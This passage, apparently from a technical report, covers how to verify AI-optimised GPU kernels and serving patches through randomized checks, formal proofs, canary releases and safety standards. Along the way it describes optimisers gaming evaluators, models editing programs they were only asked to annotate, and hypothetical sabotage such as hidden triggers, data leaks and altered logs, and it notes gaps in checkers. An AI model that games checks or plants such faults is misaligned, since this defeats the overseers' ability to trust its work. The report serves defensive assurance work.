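| A kernel with its own launch code | Potentially anything the serving process can reach | Leaked data or weights, altered logs |
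| A change to request handling, memory management or logging | The same, and possibly connected systems | The same, and damage to those systems |
| A change to a compiler, evaluator or release tool | Later patches | Harm from patches it let through |

The sceptical case is convincing for the first two rows, provided the confinement is real. Wafer's kernel accidentally used memory beyond its allocation, and AMD's software still ran it, so a fixed interface does not guarantee that a kernel stays within its own data. The case is much weaker for the other rows, which describe the kinds of patches that agents write when they optimise whole serving systems.

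Sceptics can also point to the lack of known cases. Lin and colleagues, Qu and colleagues, and Baslak and colleagues all describe exploits that were attempts to raise a score or avoid work. None of these groups reports an optimiser planting code to do harm after release. Since the projects examined many thousands of submissions, this is some evidence against frequent, crude sabotage, but it is weak evidence against well-hidden sabotage because their detectors checked for false speedups and skipped work.

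Rollback works well for slow code, crashes and obvious errors, but only after someone notices the problem. That can take time even with accidental faults in serving systems. A hostile patch could be harder to notice if it can change the logs, and restoring the old code would not recover a stolen copy of the weights.

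## Proofs and checks that hold against any optimiser

Tests can miss a fault that appears only under a particular trigger, and a rollback cannot undo a leak. For some properties, however, an evaluator can rule out every fault without knowing where to look or who wrote the code. The evaluator can also be far simpler than the optimiser, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than finding it.

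### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose a kernel receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as their product. The evaluator draws a random vector r, in which each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This only multiplies matrices by vectors, which takes much less computation than multiplying A by B.

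Take this example, with semicolons between the rows:

A = [1, 2; 3, 4], B = [5, 6; 7, 8], AB = [19, 22; 43, 50]

If the kernel returns 51 instead of 50 in the last position, the four possible vectors give these results:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

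This wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product passes more often. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 shifts that row of the difference between A(Br) and Cr by the size of the error. The difference in that row can be zero for at most one of the two values, so the chance of passing is at most 1/2. The chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random vector, is at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

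The bound applies to every wrong C, however capable the optimiser. The evaluator must draw r after the kernel has returned C. If r were known in advance to be (1, 0), a kernel could put anything in the second column and still pass. Trying many candidates gives a wrong product little chance of passing. If each of the 9,900 bad candidates in the earlier selection example returned a wrong product, the chance that any of them passed would be at most about 0.9% with 20 rounds and less than one in 100 million with 40.

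Each round needs three matrix-vector products of about 2n² operations each, so 20 rounds take about 120n² operations, compared with 2n³ for the multiplication. At n = 4,096 that is 2 billion operations against 137 billion, or about 1.5%. The check takes a larger share of the running time because it has to read all three matrices. With 16-bit numbers, reading them takes an H100 about 0.03 milliseconds at its advertised memory speed, roughly a fifth of the minimum time for the multiplication.

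Rounding weakens the guarantee. Because A(Br) and Cr add up the same products in different orders, the evaluator must allow differences up to a threshold τ. If τ is large enough to cover the rounding error, a matrix C with an entry wrong by more than 4τ still fails each round with probability at least one half, but smaller errors can pass every round.

The threshold can be large. If the entries of A and B are random numbers between 0 and 1 and n is 4,096, a typical entry of C is about 1,024 and a typical entry of Cr is about 2 million. 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are spaced 0.125 or 0.25 apart, so an error of 0.05 in one entry of C can be lost in a single rounding. Running the check in 64-bit arithmetic removes most of the check's own rounding error, but the legitimate rounding errors in C still add up.

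Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, draw r from a normal distribution instead. They show that a wrong product passes k rounds with probability pᵏ, where p is very small but depends on the fault and the number format. Freivalds' original guarantee is exact for integer matrices, provided no sum overflows.

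### Checking outputs or checking programs

An engineer can run Freivalds' check inside the serving system on every product a kernel returns, and use the reference program whenever a product fails. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed this approach in 1989 and called it program checking. It catches a wrong answer when one occurs, but doesn't establish that the kernel is right in general. It therefore works on a kernel with a hidden trigger, and also catches errors from the compiler or the chip.

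*Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) points out that program checking is worthwhile only if the check takes much less time than repeating the computation. ReLU has no such check, since verifying each output takes as long as computing it. A check on a matrix product also covers only the output, so a kernel could return the right product and still copy a user's data.

Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced translation validation in 1998. After a compiler translates a program, and before anyone uses the result, a separate tool tries to prove that the translation behaves like the original on every input. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the tool checks each translation.

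NVIDIA used a related method when its agents translated 24 GPU operators from Python to Rust. The same compiler turns both versions into the same kind of intermediate code, a form between source code and machine instructions. According to Diario TI, the process compares the two versions' intermediate code for structural differences and runs functional tests. The Rust versions averaged 99.5% of the Python versions' speed over 347 configurations.

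If the intermediate code is identical, the translation preserves the results and the kernel's running time on the chip, whatever the agent intended. But a faster algorithm would produce different intermediate code, so the comparison is much better suited to translation than to optimisation. Using Rust also removes some faults. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* proves that the safe part of NVIDIA's Rust kernel language excludes data races, in which one thread writes to memory while another is using it. Preventing access outside a buffer still requires some run-time checks.

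With proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, the supplier sends a proof along with the program. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof and rejects the program if any step fails. Checking the proof is mechanical, even though finding it may take great ingenuity. The supplier can therefore be an untrusted model, as long as the checker is sound and the proof covers the right property.

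### Rice's theorem and restricted programs

By Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team cites, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of what it computes, such as always matching a reference. For any program P, one can write a kernel that first runs P and then does exactly what the reference does. This kernel matches the reference only if P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

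A checker can avoid this limit by accepting only some programs. Many GPU kernels are simple enough to check because their tensor sizes are fixed and their loops and memory addresses do not depend on the data. Such a kernel amounts to a list of arithmetic steps, so each output is a formula in the inputs, and the checker only has to decide whether two formulas are equal.

Mirage, an earlier system that searches for faster tensor programs, checks whether two programs are equivalent by running both on random inputs from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements and no rounding. If the programs compute different polynomials, the difference between them is a polynomial of some degree d. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this difference is zero on at most a fraction d/p of inputs, where p is the number of elements in the field. With d = 10 and p = 10,007, a single test misses the difference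 at most 0.1% of the time. Random testing of ordinary code has no such guarantee, because a fault can affect as few as one input in a billion.

Exponentials, which softmax needs, are harder to handle. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, say the procedure that Mirage uses for them lacks a proof of soundness. Their own tool, Volta, derives a formula for each output and decides exactly whether two such formulas are equal. A plain softmax computes

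yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

FlashAttention subtracts the largest input, M, from every x before taking the exponential, to avoid huge intermediate values. Multiplying the top and bottom of its formula by exp(M) gives the plain version, so the two are equal in exact arithmetic. Volta proved this equivalence for several attention kernels, each in under three minutes. The general-purpose solver Z3 stopped without an answer on the same FlashAttention formulas without masking.

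Volta rejects any kernel whose branches depend on the input data, including one that branches on a secret 64-bit number and would pass random tests.

Volta also rejected three of seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they contained data races. It found reads beyond the end of an array in a convolution kernel written by a language model. Such reads caused no crash on the chips that Driscoll and colleagues tried, and NVIDIA's checking tool could miss them.

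However, Volta compares only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way. Driscoll and colleagues point out that it could check several blocks in parallel, though this might take too much computation for very large models. Until it does, an optimiser could exploit the gap by putting a fault in any other block.

### Proving GPU kernels correct

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use language models to write complete proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checks every step. Before seeing any kernel, the researchers define what each GPU operation does and test the definitions against real chips. Fixed software then uses those definitions to translate each kernel into Lean. Lean checks that the kernel has no data races, an agent divides it into manageable segments, and agents prove that the segments together compute the same function as the PyTorch reference.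 If an agent makes a mistake, the proof fails, so the mistake cannot produce a false certificate.

Zhang and colleagues describe a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that lacks one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Without it, a thread may overwrite data that another thread is still reading. The kernel can pass every test on a chip where the threads happen to finish in a safe order. The race check finds the fault and shows where the barrier belongs.

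*LARK* verified 10 of 12 single operations in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU code, with the open model GLM 5.3 writing the proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five combined operations, including attention. Zhang and colleagues introduced 42 small errors into verified kernels, and *LARK* rejected every altered version.

They also tried ten kernels from open-source libraries, including vLLM. Nine passed, and the tenth had a data race that is harmless because the program discards the affected value. However, the proofs apply to versions of the kernels that the researchers had to adapt, and in nine of the ten the adaptation changed the meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

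*LARK* does not prove that a kernel stays within its allocated memory, because its model of the GPU has unlimited memory. A kernel could return the right result and also write somewhere it shouldn't, so *LARK* could miss an overrun like the one in Wafer's kernel. *RESOLVE* (2026), which combines tests with proofs, compares all of memory between runs instead of only the output, so it can detect some stray writes that vary from run to run.

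*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tries to prove that a kernel uses memory and threads safely, but not that it computes the right values. A language model adds annotations that state which memory each thread may use, and VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks them. Of 740 implementations, the system proved 84 safe (11.4%), reported potential bugs in 582 and could not decide the remaining 74.

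Most of the potential bugs were integer overflows or misaligned memory accesses. One pooling kernel, for example, overflows if a batch contains more than 65,536 items with 32,768 channels each. An engineer who knows that the serving system never uses such sizes could ignore this finding, so the 78.6% rate of potential bugs is not the share of kernels likely to fail in practice.

The low success rate is also a poor guide to how many kernels agents could make provably safe. Chatterjee and colleagues put the verifier inside an optimisation loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 11 KernelBench tasks. The loop accepted a kernel as the new best only if the verifier proved it safe, and the agent received the reasons for any failure. All 77 searches ended with a verified kernel, and their average speedup was 99% of that achieved without the verifier. Only 12 of the 77 searches run without the verifier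 ended with a kernel that it could prove safe.

Running the verifier only on each new best kernel kept the number of proofs manageable. The 77 searches needed 341 verification runs, an average of between four and five each, with a median of 12 minutes per run. Checking every kernel from the unrestricted searches afterwards worked less well, because it left 31 searches with a safe kernel, often a slow one from an early round.

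False rejections still affected the search. On two matrix-multiplication tasks, the agent initially abandoned NVIDIA's fast matrix library because it assumed that the verifier could not handle library calls. Its kernels were at most 2.6x faster, compared with about 20x without the verifier. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that such calls were acceptable raised the speedup to 21.5x.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, prove both properties and also model 32-bit rounding. They gave two models up to five valid attempts at each of 30 KernelBench problems. With Claude Opus 5, they proved that a sequential translation of the kernel returned the right values on all 30 problems and that the kernel was safe on 23. Claude Opus 5 met both requirements on 22 problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra met both on 11.

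The proofs exposed errors that a tolerance would normally hide. One kernel returned negative zero where PyTorch returns positive zero, which rarely matters. More seriously, GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax failed in all five attempts because it used a maximum function that ignores NaNs.

Other systems cover narrower groups of kernels. *ProofWright* (2025) reports an average overhead of about 3 minutes per kernel. Chatterjee and colleagues put its safety success rate at 74% on 100 fairly simple kernels, but it supports none of the more advanced kernels in their own study. In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja and St. John (2026) proved 16 optimised KernelBench kernels equivalent to their references and confirmed bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests. Browne and colleagues describe this work as comparing PyTorch programs with Triton kernels.

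| System | Correct values | Memory safety | No data races | Kernels verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Yes, in exact arithmetic | For the first block | For the first block | 4 of 7 tutorial reductions; all tested attention kernels | Under 3 minutes to compare formulas |
| ProofWright | Only simple element-by-element kernels | Yes | Yes | 74 of 100, for safety | About 3 minutes per kernel |
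| Browne and colleagues' system | Yes, in 32-bit arithmetic | Yes | Yes | 22 of 30 with Claude Opus 5 | About 18 minutes per problem, including writing the kernel |
| LARK | Yes, in exact arithmetic | No | Yes | 10 of 12 single operations; 5 of 5 combined ones | On average 315 million input tokens per proof with GLM 5.3, and 107 million with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| KernelArmor | No | Yes | Yes | 84 of 740 existing implementations | About $3.58 per implementation |

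The rates aren't directly comparable because each group chose different kernels, but the token counts suggest that proving values is much harder than proving safety. *KernelArmor* uses about 290,000 input and output tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per implementation, while a proof in *LARK* takes several hundred times as many.

### Wrong or empty specifications

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose the theorem is that a kernel is correct whenever its input has more than ten elements and fewer than five. No such input exists, so the theorem is true of every kernel, including one that does nothing. A less obvious version might assume that all inputs are positive, and a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged would then be provably correct.

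The danger is greatest when the optimiser writes these assumptions itself. In *KernelArmor*, the language model proposes the conditions under which the kernel is safe, using the surrounding code where available. Browne and colleagues tell their agent to choose the weakest reasonable conditions but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this. *LARK* takes the statement to be proved from the task before it receives the kernel, and proves that some input satisfies the assumptions. People still have to confirm that an agent translated the PyTorch reference into Lean correctly, since no proof covers that step.

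Zhang and colleagues cite Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, who observed models editing a program they were supposed to verify, though they had been asked only to annotate it. *KernelArmor* guards against this by removing the annotations and checking that the remaining code matches the original byte for byte. Zhang and colleagues also cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found missing assumptions, simplified problems and theorems that were only vacuously true. These audits show how easily a formal statement can be wrong, but they are not evidence that a model tried to deceive a verifier.

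Some proof checkers accept false proofs. Linux can run small programs from users inside its core if a verifier finds them safe, and recent systems let users supply a proof when the verifier cannot decide. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in one such proof checker and shows that forged proofs could make Linux accept arbitrary unsafe programs. People found these bugs, but a capable optimiser with access to the checker's code could look for similar ones. *Keel* replaces the faulty checker with one that has been proved correct and runs 1.3 times as fast.

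Lean has a small core that checks every proof, which leaves less code to trust. *LARK* also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or rely on anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. Without that rule, an agent could assume the result it had to prove.

### Rounding, compilers and speed

Volta and *LARK* both treat numbers as exact. The earlier kernel that gets stuck at 2,048 when it adds ones in FP16 would be correct in exact arithmetic, so either tool could approve it. This gap is serious because a search for speed favours lower precision. *LARK* therefore reports the results of an ordinary numerical test, with its tolerance, alongside each proof.

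Modelling the rounding has its own drawbacks. For matrix multiplication, Browne and colleagues include the order of additions in the specification, which excludes much of the reordering that makes GPU code fast. They say they were not trying to produce fast kernels. They also treat functions such as the exponential as unknown, and assume that PyTorch and the kernel use the same version. This assumption holds if both call the same routine on the same chip, but can fail if the reference runs on a CPU.

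A proof about PTX doesn't cover the NVIDIA software that turns PTX into machine instructions, or the chip that runs them. A compiler with a hidden back door, as in Thompson's lecture, could therefore alter a verified kernel. *LARK*'s definitions of GPU operations also rest partly on tests with random numbers, so they could be wrong for rare values. Program checking complements such a proof because it examines the output that the chip produced.

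These tools also cannot handle many features of fast kernels. *LARK* does not support BF16, 8-bit numbers or the asynchronous operations that let newer chips move data while they calculate. Volta does not support square roots, which most normalisation layers need.

Proofs about larger systems take far more work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines for each line of the system, and took 102 days with the help of AI agents. It shows that the system does not crash, but it does not show that programs cannot leak data to each other. A similar proof about a serving system would therefore not rule out the most serious kinds of sabotage.

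No proof in these systems covers running time, which depends on the chip's caches, its clock rate and whatever else it is running. Proving that a kernel's output values are correct removes false speedups that come from skipping necessary work, such as returning a stored answer. If the evaluator also accepts only the GPU kernel and supplies the launch code itself, the candidate has no ordinary program code with which to replace the timer. The evaluator still has to measure how fast the kernel runs, and choosing the fastest of many verified kernels still favours those whose measured times were low by chance.

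## What evidence should be required before a patch reaches production

Most optimised code comes without a proof of correctness, and even a kernel that has one still needs a fair measurement of its speed. An engineer therefore needs other evidence before putting such code into a serving system. The order of the tests matters because the later ones expose real users to any fault that the earlier ones missed.

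### From the winning candidate to live traffic

Suppose a search ends with an attention kernel that appears to run 1.6 times as fast as the old one. The kernel can then go through these steps:

1. Independent re-test: engineers check and time the kernel again with an evaluator that the search never used.
2. Whole-model quality check: they run the complete model with the new kernel and compare its answers and speed with the old version's.
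3. Shadow run: the serving system sends copies of live requests to the new code, but users receive only the old code's answers.
4. Canary release: a small share of users receives the new code's answers.
5. Monitoring: software tracks errors, speed, memory use and answer quality as the share grows.
6. Rollback: engineers restore the old version if something goes wrong.

A re-test is most useful when it differs from the evaluator that guided the search. In the audit by Shah and Shrestha, the usual test, which uses a few random inputs, accepted 1,487 kernels that their stricter verifier rejected. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier and failed the usual test. Running the usual test a second time would probably have repeated most of those mistakes.

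A kernel can pass tests in isolation and still harm the model, because the model may run it dozens of times for each word and small errors can add up. The model also speeds up less than the kernel does, because the kernel accounts for only part of the time each request takes. According to AMD's *GEAK v4*, version 4 of the company's kernel optimiser adds an end-to-end validation gate, while version 3 relied on benchmarks of single kernels.

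Shadow runs work best when the new code must produce exactly the same output as the old code, because every mismatch is then a failure. This requirement is sometimes realistic, as InfoQ reports that Klarna's optimised training pipeline kept the bit-exact reproducibility that financial regulation demands. Where the two versions may round differently, comparing a language model's finished answers is misleading, because one changed word can change the rest of the answer. Engineers can instead give both versions the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next word.

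A shadow run protects users from wrong answers, but it can still leak their data because the new code receives their real requests. If the patch could open a network connection, engineers need to block network access before the run starts.

### What companies report

Databricks, a data and AI company, uses a system called Proteus to write kernels for particular models and input sizes. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin, describes its checks. Proteus clears compiled code left over from earlier attempts, keeps some tests hidden and can time kernels with several clocks. It times the winning kernels again before the next round builds on them, and flags speedups that exceed the chip's physical limits.

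The company claims that its kernels for one Qwen model are 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM. It describes the search step by step for only one kernel. That kernel reached a 1.6x speedup, and Li and colleagues consider it safe only for the input size it was written for. Their account covers little beyond the re-test and describes no shadow run, canary release or rollback.

Meta's optimiser, KernelEvolve, writes kernels for the models that rank advertisements. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the system raised one model's inference throughput by more than 60% and that its code serves trillions of requests a day. Meta calls the finished kernels fully validated and ready for production, but the post doesn't describe release stages or give a rollback rate.

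The post also describes the correctness check as "bitwise accuracy", which would mean identical outputs. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the technical paper on the system, instead describes a comparison within tolerances. For one convolution kernel, Meta allowed an absolute error of 10⁻⁴ and a relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is a normal way to test a kernel, but it guarantees much less than the post implies.

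Meta has a useful safeguard against slow kernels. It tests candidates on each type of chip and keeps the standard library's version where the new one is slower. In 16-bit arithmetic, the convolution kernel ran 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's at the size Meta uses in production, but only 0.63 times as fast at one size with many more channels. A fallback that depends on speed would not catch a fast kernel that produced incorrect results.

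Google has published the most detailed outcomes, though for ordinary C++ programs rather than GPU kernels. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches Google's code for known kinds of waste, such as unnecessary copying, and has a language model fix them. Google runs every test that a change could affect. The model then reviews its own work against a checklist, and the engineers who own the code decide whether to accept the change. After release, a profiler samples performance across Google's servers, and other tools automatically roll back changes that cause regressions.

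Google says it has put more than 6,400 of these changes into production and that over 99.5% of them did not cause a rollback. In its breakdown of three kinds of change, automated checks rejected 16% to 37% of the generated changes, and human reviewers rejected a further 23% to 47%. The published percentages imply about 15 rollbacks among 4,800 changes that reached production, or 0.3%.

This low rate is due in large part to the reviewers and the small size of the changes, which average about four lines. It also counts only the faults that somebody noticed. A reviewer caused at least one rollback by choosing a different function over ECO's correct change, which greatly increased processor use. The rate probably doesn't apply to machine-written kernels, since half of those in Amazon's search were longer than about 7,000 lines.

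ECO may also be less likely than a search for the fastest kernel to select a patch because of a fault in its tests. Google can't try many versions of a change in production, so Lin, Maas and colleagues tested a rule of choosing in advance the version that alters the original code least. On three small benchmarks, this version nearly always ran at least as fast as the median one. The rule gives up some speed, but it doesn't favour candidates whose scores come from a fault in the test.

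Some engineers now leave the source code entirely to agents. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes kernels that won three awards in a contest with 245 submissions. Even when people steered the agents, they did not open the kernels' source code. The same group has built VibeServe, which generates a complete serving system, including its scheduler and memory management. Anyone who released such a system without reading its code would need a substitute for the human review that Google relies on.

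### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, even though the company already used benchmarks, safety evaluations and canary releases. Anthropic does not attribute any of the bugs to an AI optimiser, but they show that ordinary release checks can miss such faults.

| Fault | Known extent | Duration |
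|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August until a fix on 4 September, which took two more weeks to reach every platform |
| A misconfiguration made unsuitable words likely | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 25 August to 2 September |
| The most probable word sometimes dropped out | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | About 25 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 |

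The routing fault grew on 29 August, when engineers made an unrelated change to load balancing that sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than average. A canary release in early August could not have shown how the system would behave after the load balancing changed.

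The misconfiguration involved a performance optimisation that ran while the model produced text. It occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The dropped words are the closest parallel to a bad kernel. Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next words because it was faster than the exact method. A compiler bug could make the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a separate precision problem had accidentally masked this bug. The bug appeared in August, when they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround.

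The fault was also hard to reproduce, because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were active. A kernel with such a fault could pass every test when run alone but fail inside the full system.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. The evaluations were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

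The noise is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, which lowers its accuracy to 79.36%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 62,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks contain. A test that bypassed the production router would miss the routing fault no matter how many questions it had. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

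Comparing outputs one by one is much more sensitive than comparing averages. If the two versions should give identical results, 373 requests are enough for a 95% chance of including one that the fault affects.

### What a clean canary can show

A monitor can recognise some failures, such as crashes, without any comparison. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one in a million requests takes 3 million requests without a failure, by the rule of three. A canary serving 100 requests a second would reach that number in 8.3 hours.

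The calculation assumes that the monitor notices every failure. If it notices only a fraction s of them, the limit after n clean requests rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), and the canary has to run for longer:

| Share of failures noticed | Clean requests needed for one in a million | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million | 8.3 hours |
| 10% | 30 million | 3.5 days |
| 1% | 300 million | 35 days |

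A serving system can detect nearly every crash, but perhaps very few wrong answers that read well. For example, when Claude's users began to complain in early August, Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. If a patch secretly copies data without changing the answers, the detection rate s may be zero, and then no number of clean requests is evidence that the patch is safe.

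Requests in a canary are also more alike than assumed in the calculation. An eight-hour overnight canary may miss peak traffic. Batch size can depend on how many requests arrive together, and Anthropic's approximate method failed only at certain batch sizes. Besides counting requests, engineers should therefore check that the canary has covered every batch size and input length used in production.

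Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a canary. A patch that fails on one request in a million has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million requests without a failure. If an optimiser submits 20 such patches, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Unless someone limits the attempts, the optimiser can exploit the canary as it would any other evaluator.

Small failure rates also add up. If a company releases 200 patches a year and each one causes a failure in one of every million requests, the whole system could fail in one of every 5,000.

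Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) examined the limits of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems such as flight controls, where the target may be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

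Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability-growth models extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, but they too need an impractical amount of testing. Voting among several separately written programs depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can establish this at such low failure rates. The same difficulty applies to combining evaluators, which may all miss the same bad patch.

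A large serving system can collect evidence faster than an aircraft can because it handles so many requests. At a million requests a second, it would collect 3 billion in 50 minutes. But by then the patch would already have reached many users, and the result would still cover only failures that a monitor can recognise.

### What existing standards would demand

Several industries have standards for software that testing alone cannot show to be reliable, and for the tools that produce it. None of the standards below has specific requirements for code that a model has selected by its score, but many of their rules would still be useful.

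DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, determines when a software tool must be qualified, which means shown to be dependable enough for its job. DO-330 explains how to qualify it. A tool needs no qualification if engineers fully verify its output by the usual methods. An AI optimiser could therefore remain unqualified, but the burden of qualification would move to the evaluator, since engineers would rely on it to find the optimiser's errors.

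Under DO-178C's usual methods, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements. For the most critical software, their tests must also exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A kernel with a special case for one 64-bit number would contain a branch that ordinary tests never ran, and engineers would have to explain or remove it. Checking coverage this way is far better than random testing for finding such a trigger, though a capable optimiser might hide the trigger in arithmetic that has no branch.

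DO-178C usually puts tools that only check code in the lightest of its five qualification levels, because they can miss an error but cannot insert one. That is reasonable if programmers' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's weaknesses. But an optimiser that searches for patches that score well on an evaluator tends to produce the errors the evaluator misses, so the lightest level seems too lenient for that evaluator.

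ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, fits this problem more closely. Engineers assess whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they are to prevent or detect that error. If they are highly confident that they would, the tool needs no further qualification. For an AI optimiser, that confidence should come from tests with the optimiser itself, since an evaluator that catches human mistakes may do much worse against a model searching for high-scoring patches. The standard also lets engineers count a tool's past use as evidence, but that evidence is much weaker once someone has replaced the model inside the tool.

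SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses the risk that someone alters a program between the test and the release. It requires a provenance record of the source code and build process that produced the program. Higher levels require a signature and an isolated build. For an optimised kernel, the record should also identify the evaluator, the compiler version and the chip, because a test result may not hold after any of them changes. Provenance can show that the kernel in use is the one that passed the test, but the quality of the test needs separate evidence.

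NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends that software producers protect code from tampering, review it, test the finished program, keep records of each release and investigate the causes of vulnerabilities. These practices all apply to optimised code, but the framework sets no acceptable failure rate. A 2024 supplement on generative AI mainly covers the development of AI models.

An assurance case can bring the evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the attention kernel, the main claim might be that replacing the old kernel will not harm users. Supporting claims would cover the new kernel's accuracy on permitted inputs, its access to memory and the network, its real speed, and the time engineers need to restore the old version. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately, for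 example by asking how many answers the search received from the hidden test. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying assurance cases to frontier training, a much larger undertaking than releasing one patch.

Assurance cases can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe. A similar failure could happen if the team that wants a faster kernel also writes the case for releasing it.

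### Evidence by type of patch

The requirements in this table are inferred from the evidence on what each kind of patch can damage and what each kind of test can miss. No company or standard prescribes them.

| Type of patch | Before any live request | During release | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated GPU kernel, with trusted launch code | Independent tests on unseen values and sizes; timing on separate machines; a memory-safety proof where tools allow it; a whole-model comparison | Shadow comparison with the old kernel; a canary that covers all batch sizes; the old kernel as a fallback for unsupported sizes | The speed and correctness scores from the search |
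| Scheduling rule | Replay of recent workloads that the search never used; fixed limits on waiting time and resource use, enforced by other code | A canary on a few machines through a full weekly cycle; automatic rollback | A good result in the simulator |
| Code with system or network access | Full review by people who know the system; an independent search for sabotage; minimal permissions; a signed and isolated build | A shadow run with no outside connections; logs that the patch cannot alter; a slow, staged release | Any number of clean requests |

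Scheduling rules need less evidence of correctness when they only rank options that other code has already approved, as AlphaEvolve's formula for Borg does. They can still leave some jobs waiting too long, and a good average would hide this. The weekly cycle matters because demand at weekends or month-ends may differ greatly from the simulator's workloads.

For isolated kernels, a proof of memory safety is stronger evidence than many more random tests, because it covers memory accesses that no test triggered. It should be required only where verification tools can handle the kernel. Without a proof, engineers can run the kernel in a process that holds no user data beyond the kernel's inputs, if the extra communication does not cancel the speedup.

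The requirement in the last row would be very hard to meet for a whole serving system written by an agent such as VibeServe. Engineers could make the task smaller by keeping network access, logging and permissions in a short human-written program and letting the optimiser change only the rest. If they still can't review the code that has access, they should keep the old version.

### Whether the evidence costs more than the speed is worth

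Engineers may reasonably object that these checks cost more than the speed they protect. The value of a faster patch depends on the number of chips it runs on:

annual saving = chips × share of capacity saved × 8,760 hours × price per chip-hour

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $2 an hour and that the tests, review and staged release cost $25,000 per patch. On 10,000 chips, a patch that saves 3% is worth about $5.3 million a year, far more than the checks cost. To recover that cost within a year, a patch that saves 3% must run on about 48 chips, and one that saves 0.1% must run on about 1,430. If a new model makes the patch obsolete after a month, it must run on 12 times as many chips.

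The objection is therefore strong for small operators, minor gains and short-lived code. It is much weaker for large fleets, especially since many patches can share an evaluator, test machines and monitoring. Small operators can use kernels that a larger organisation has tested, although they need to repeat the tests for their own chips and input sizes.

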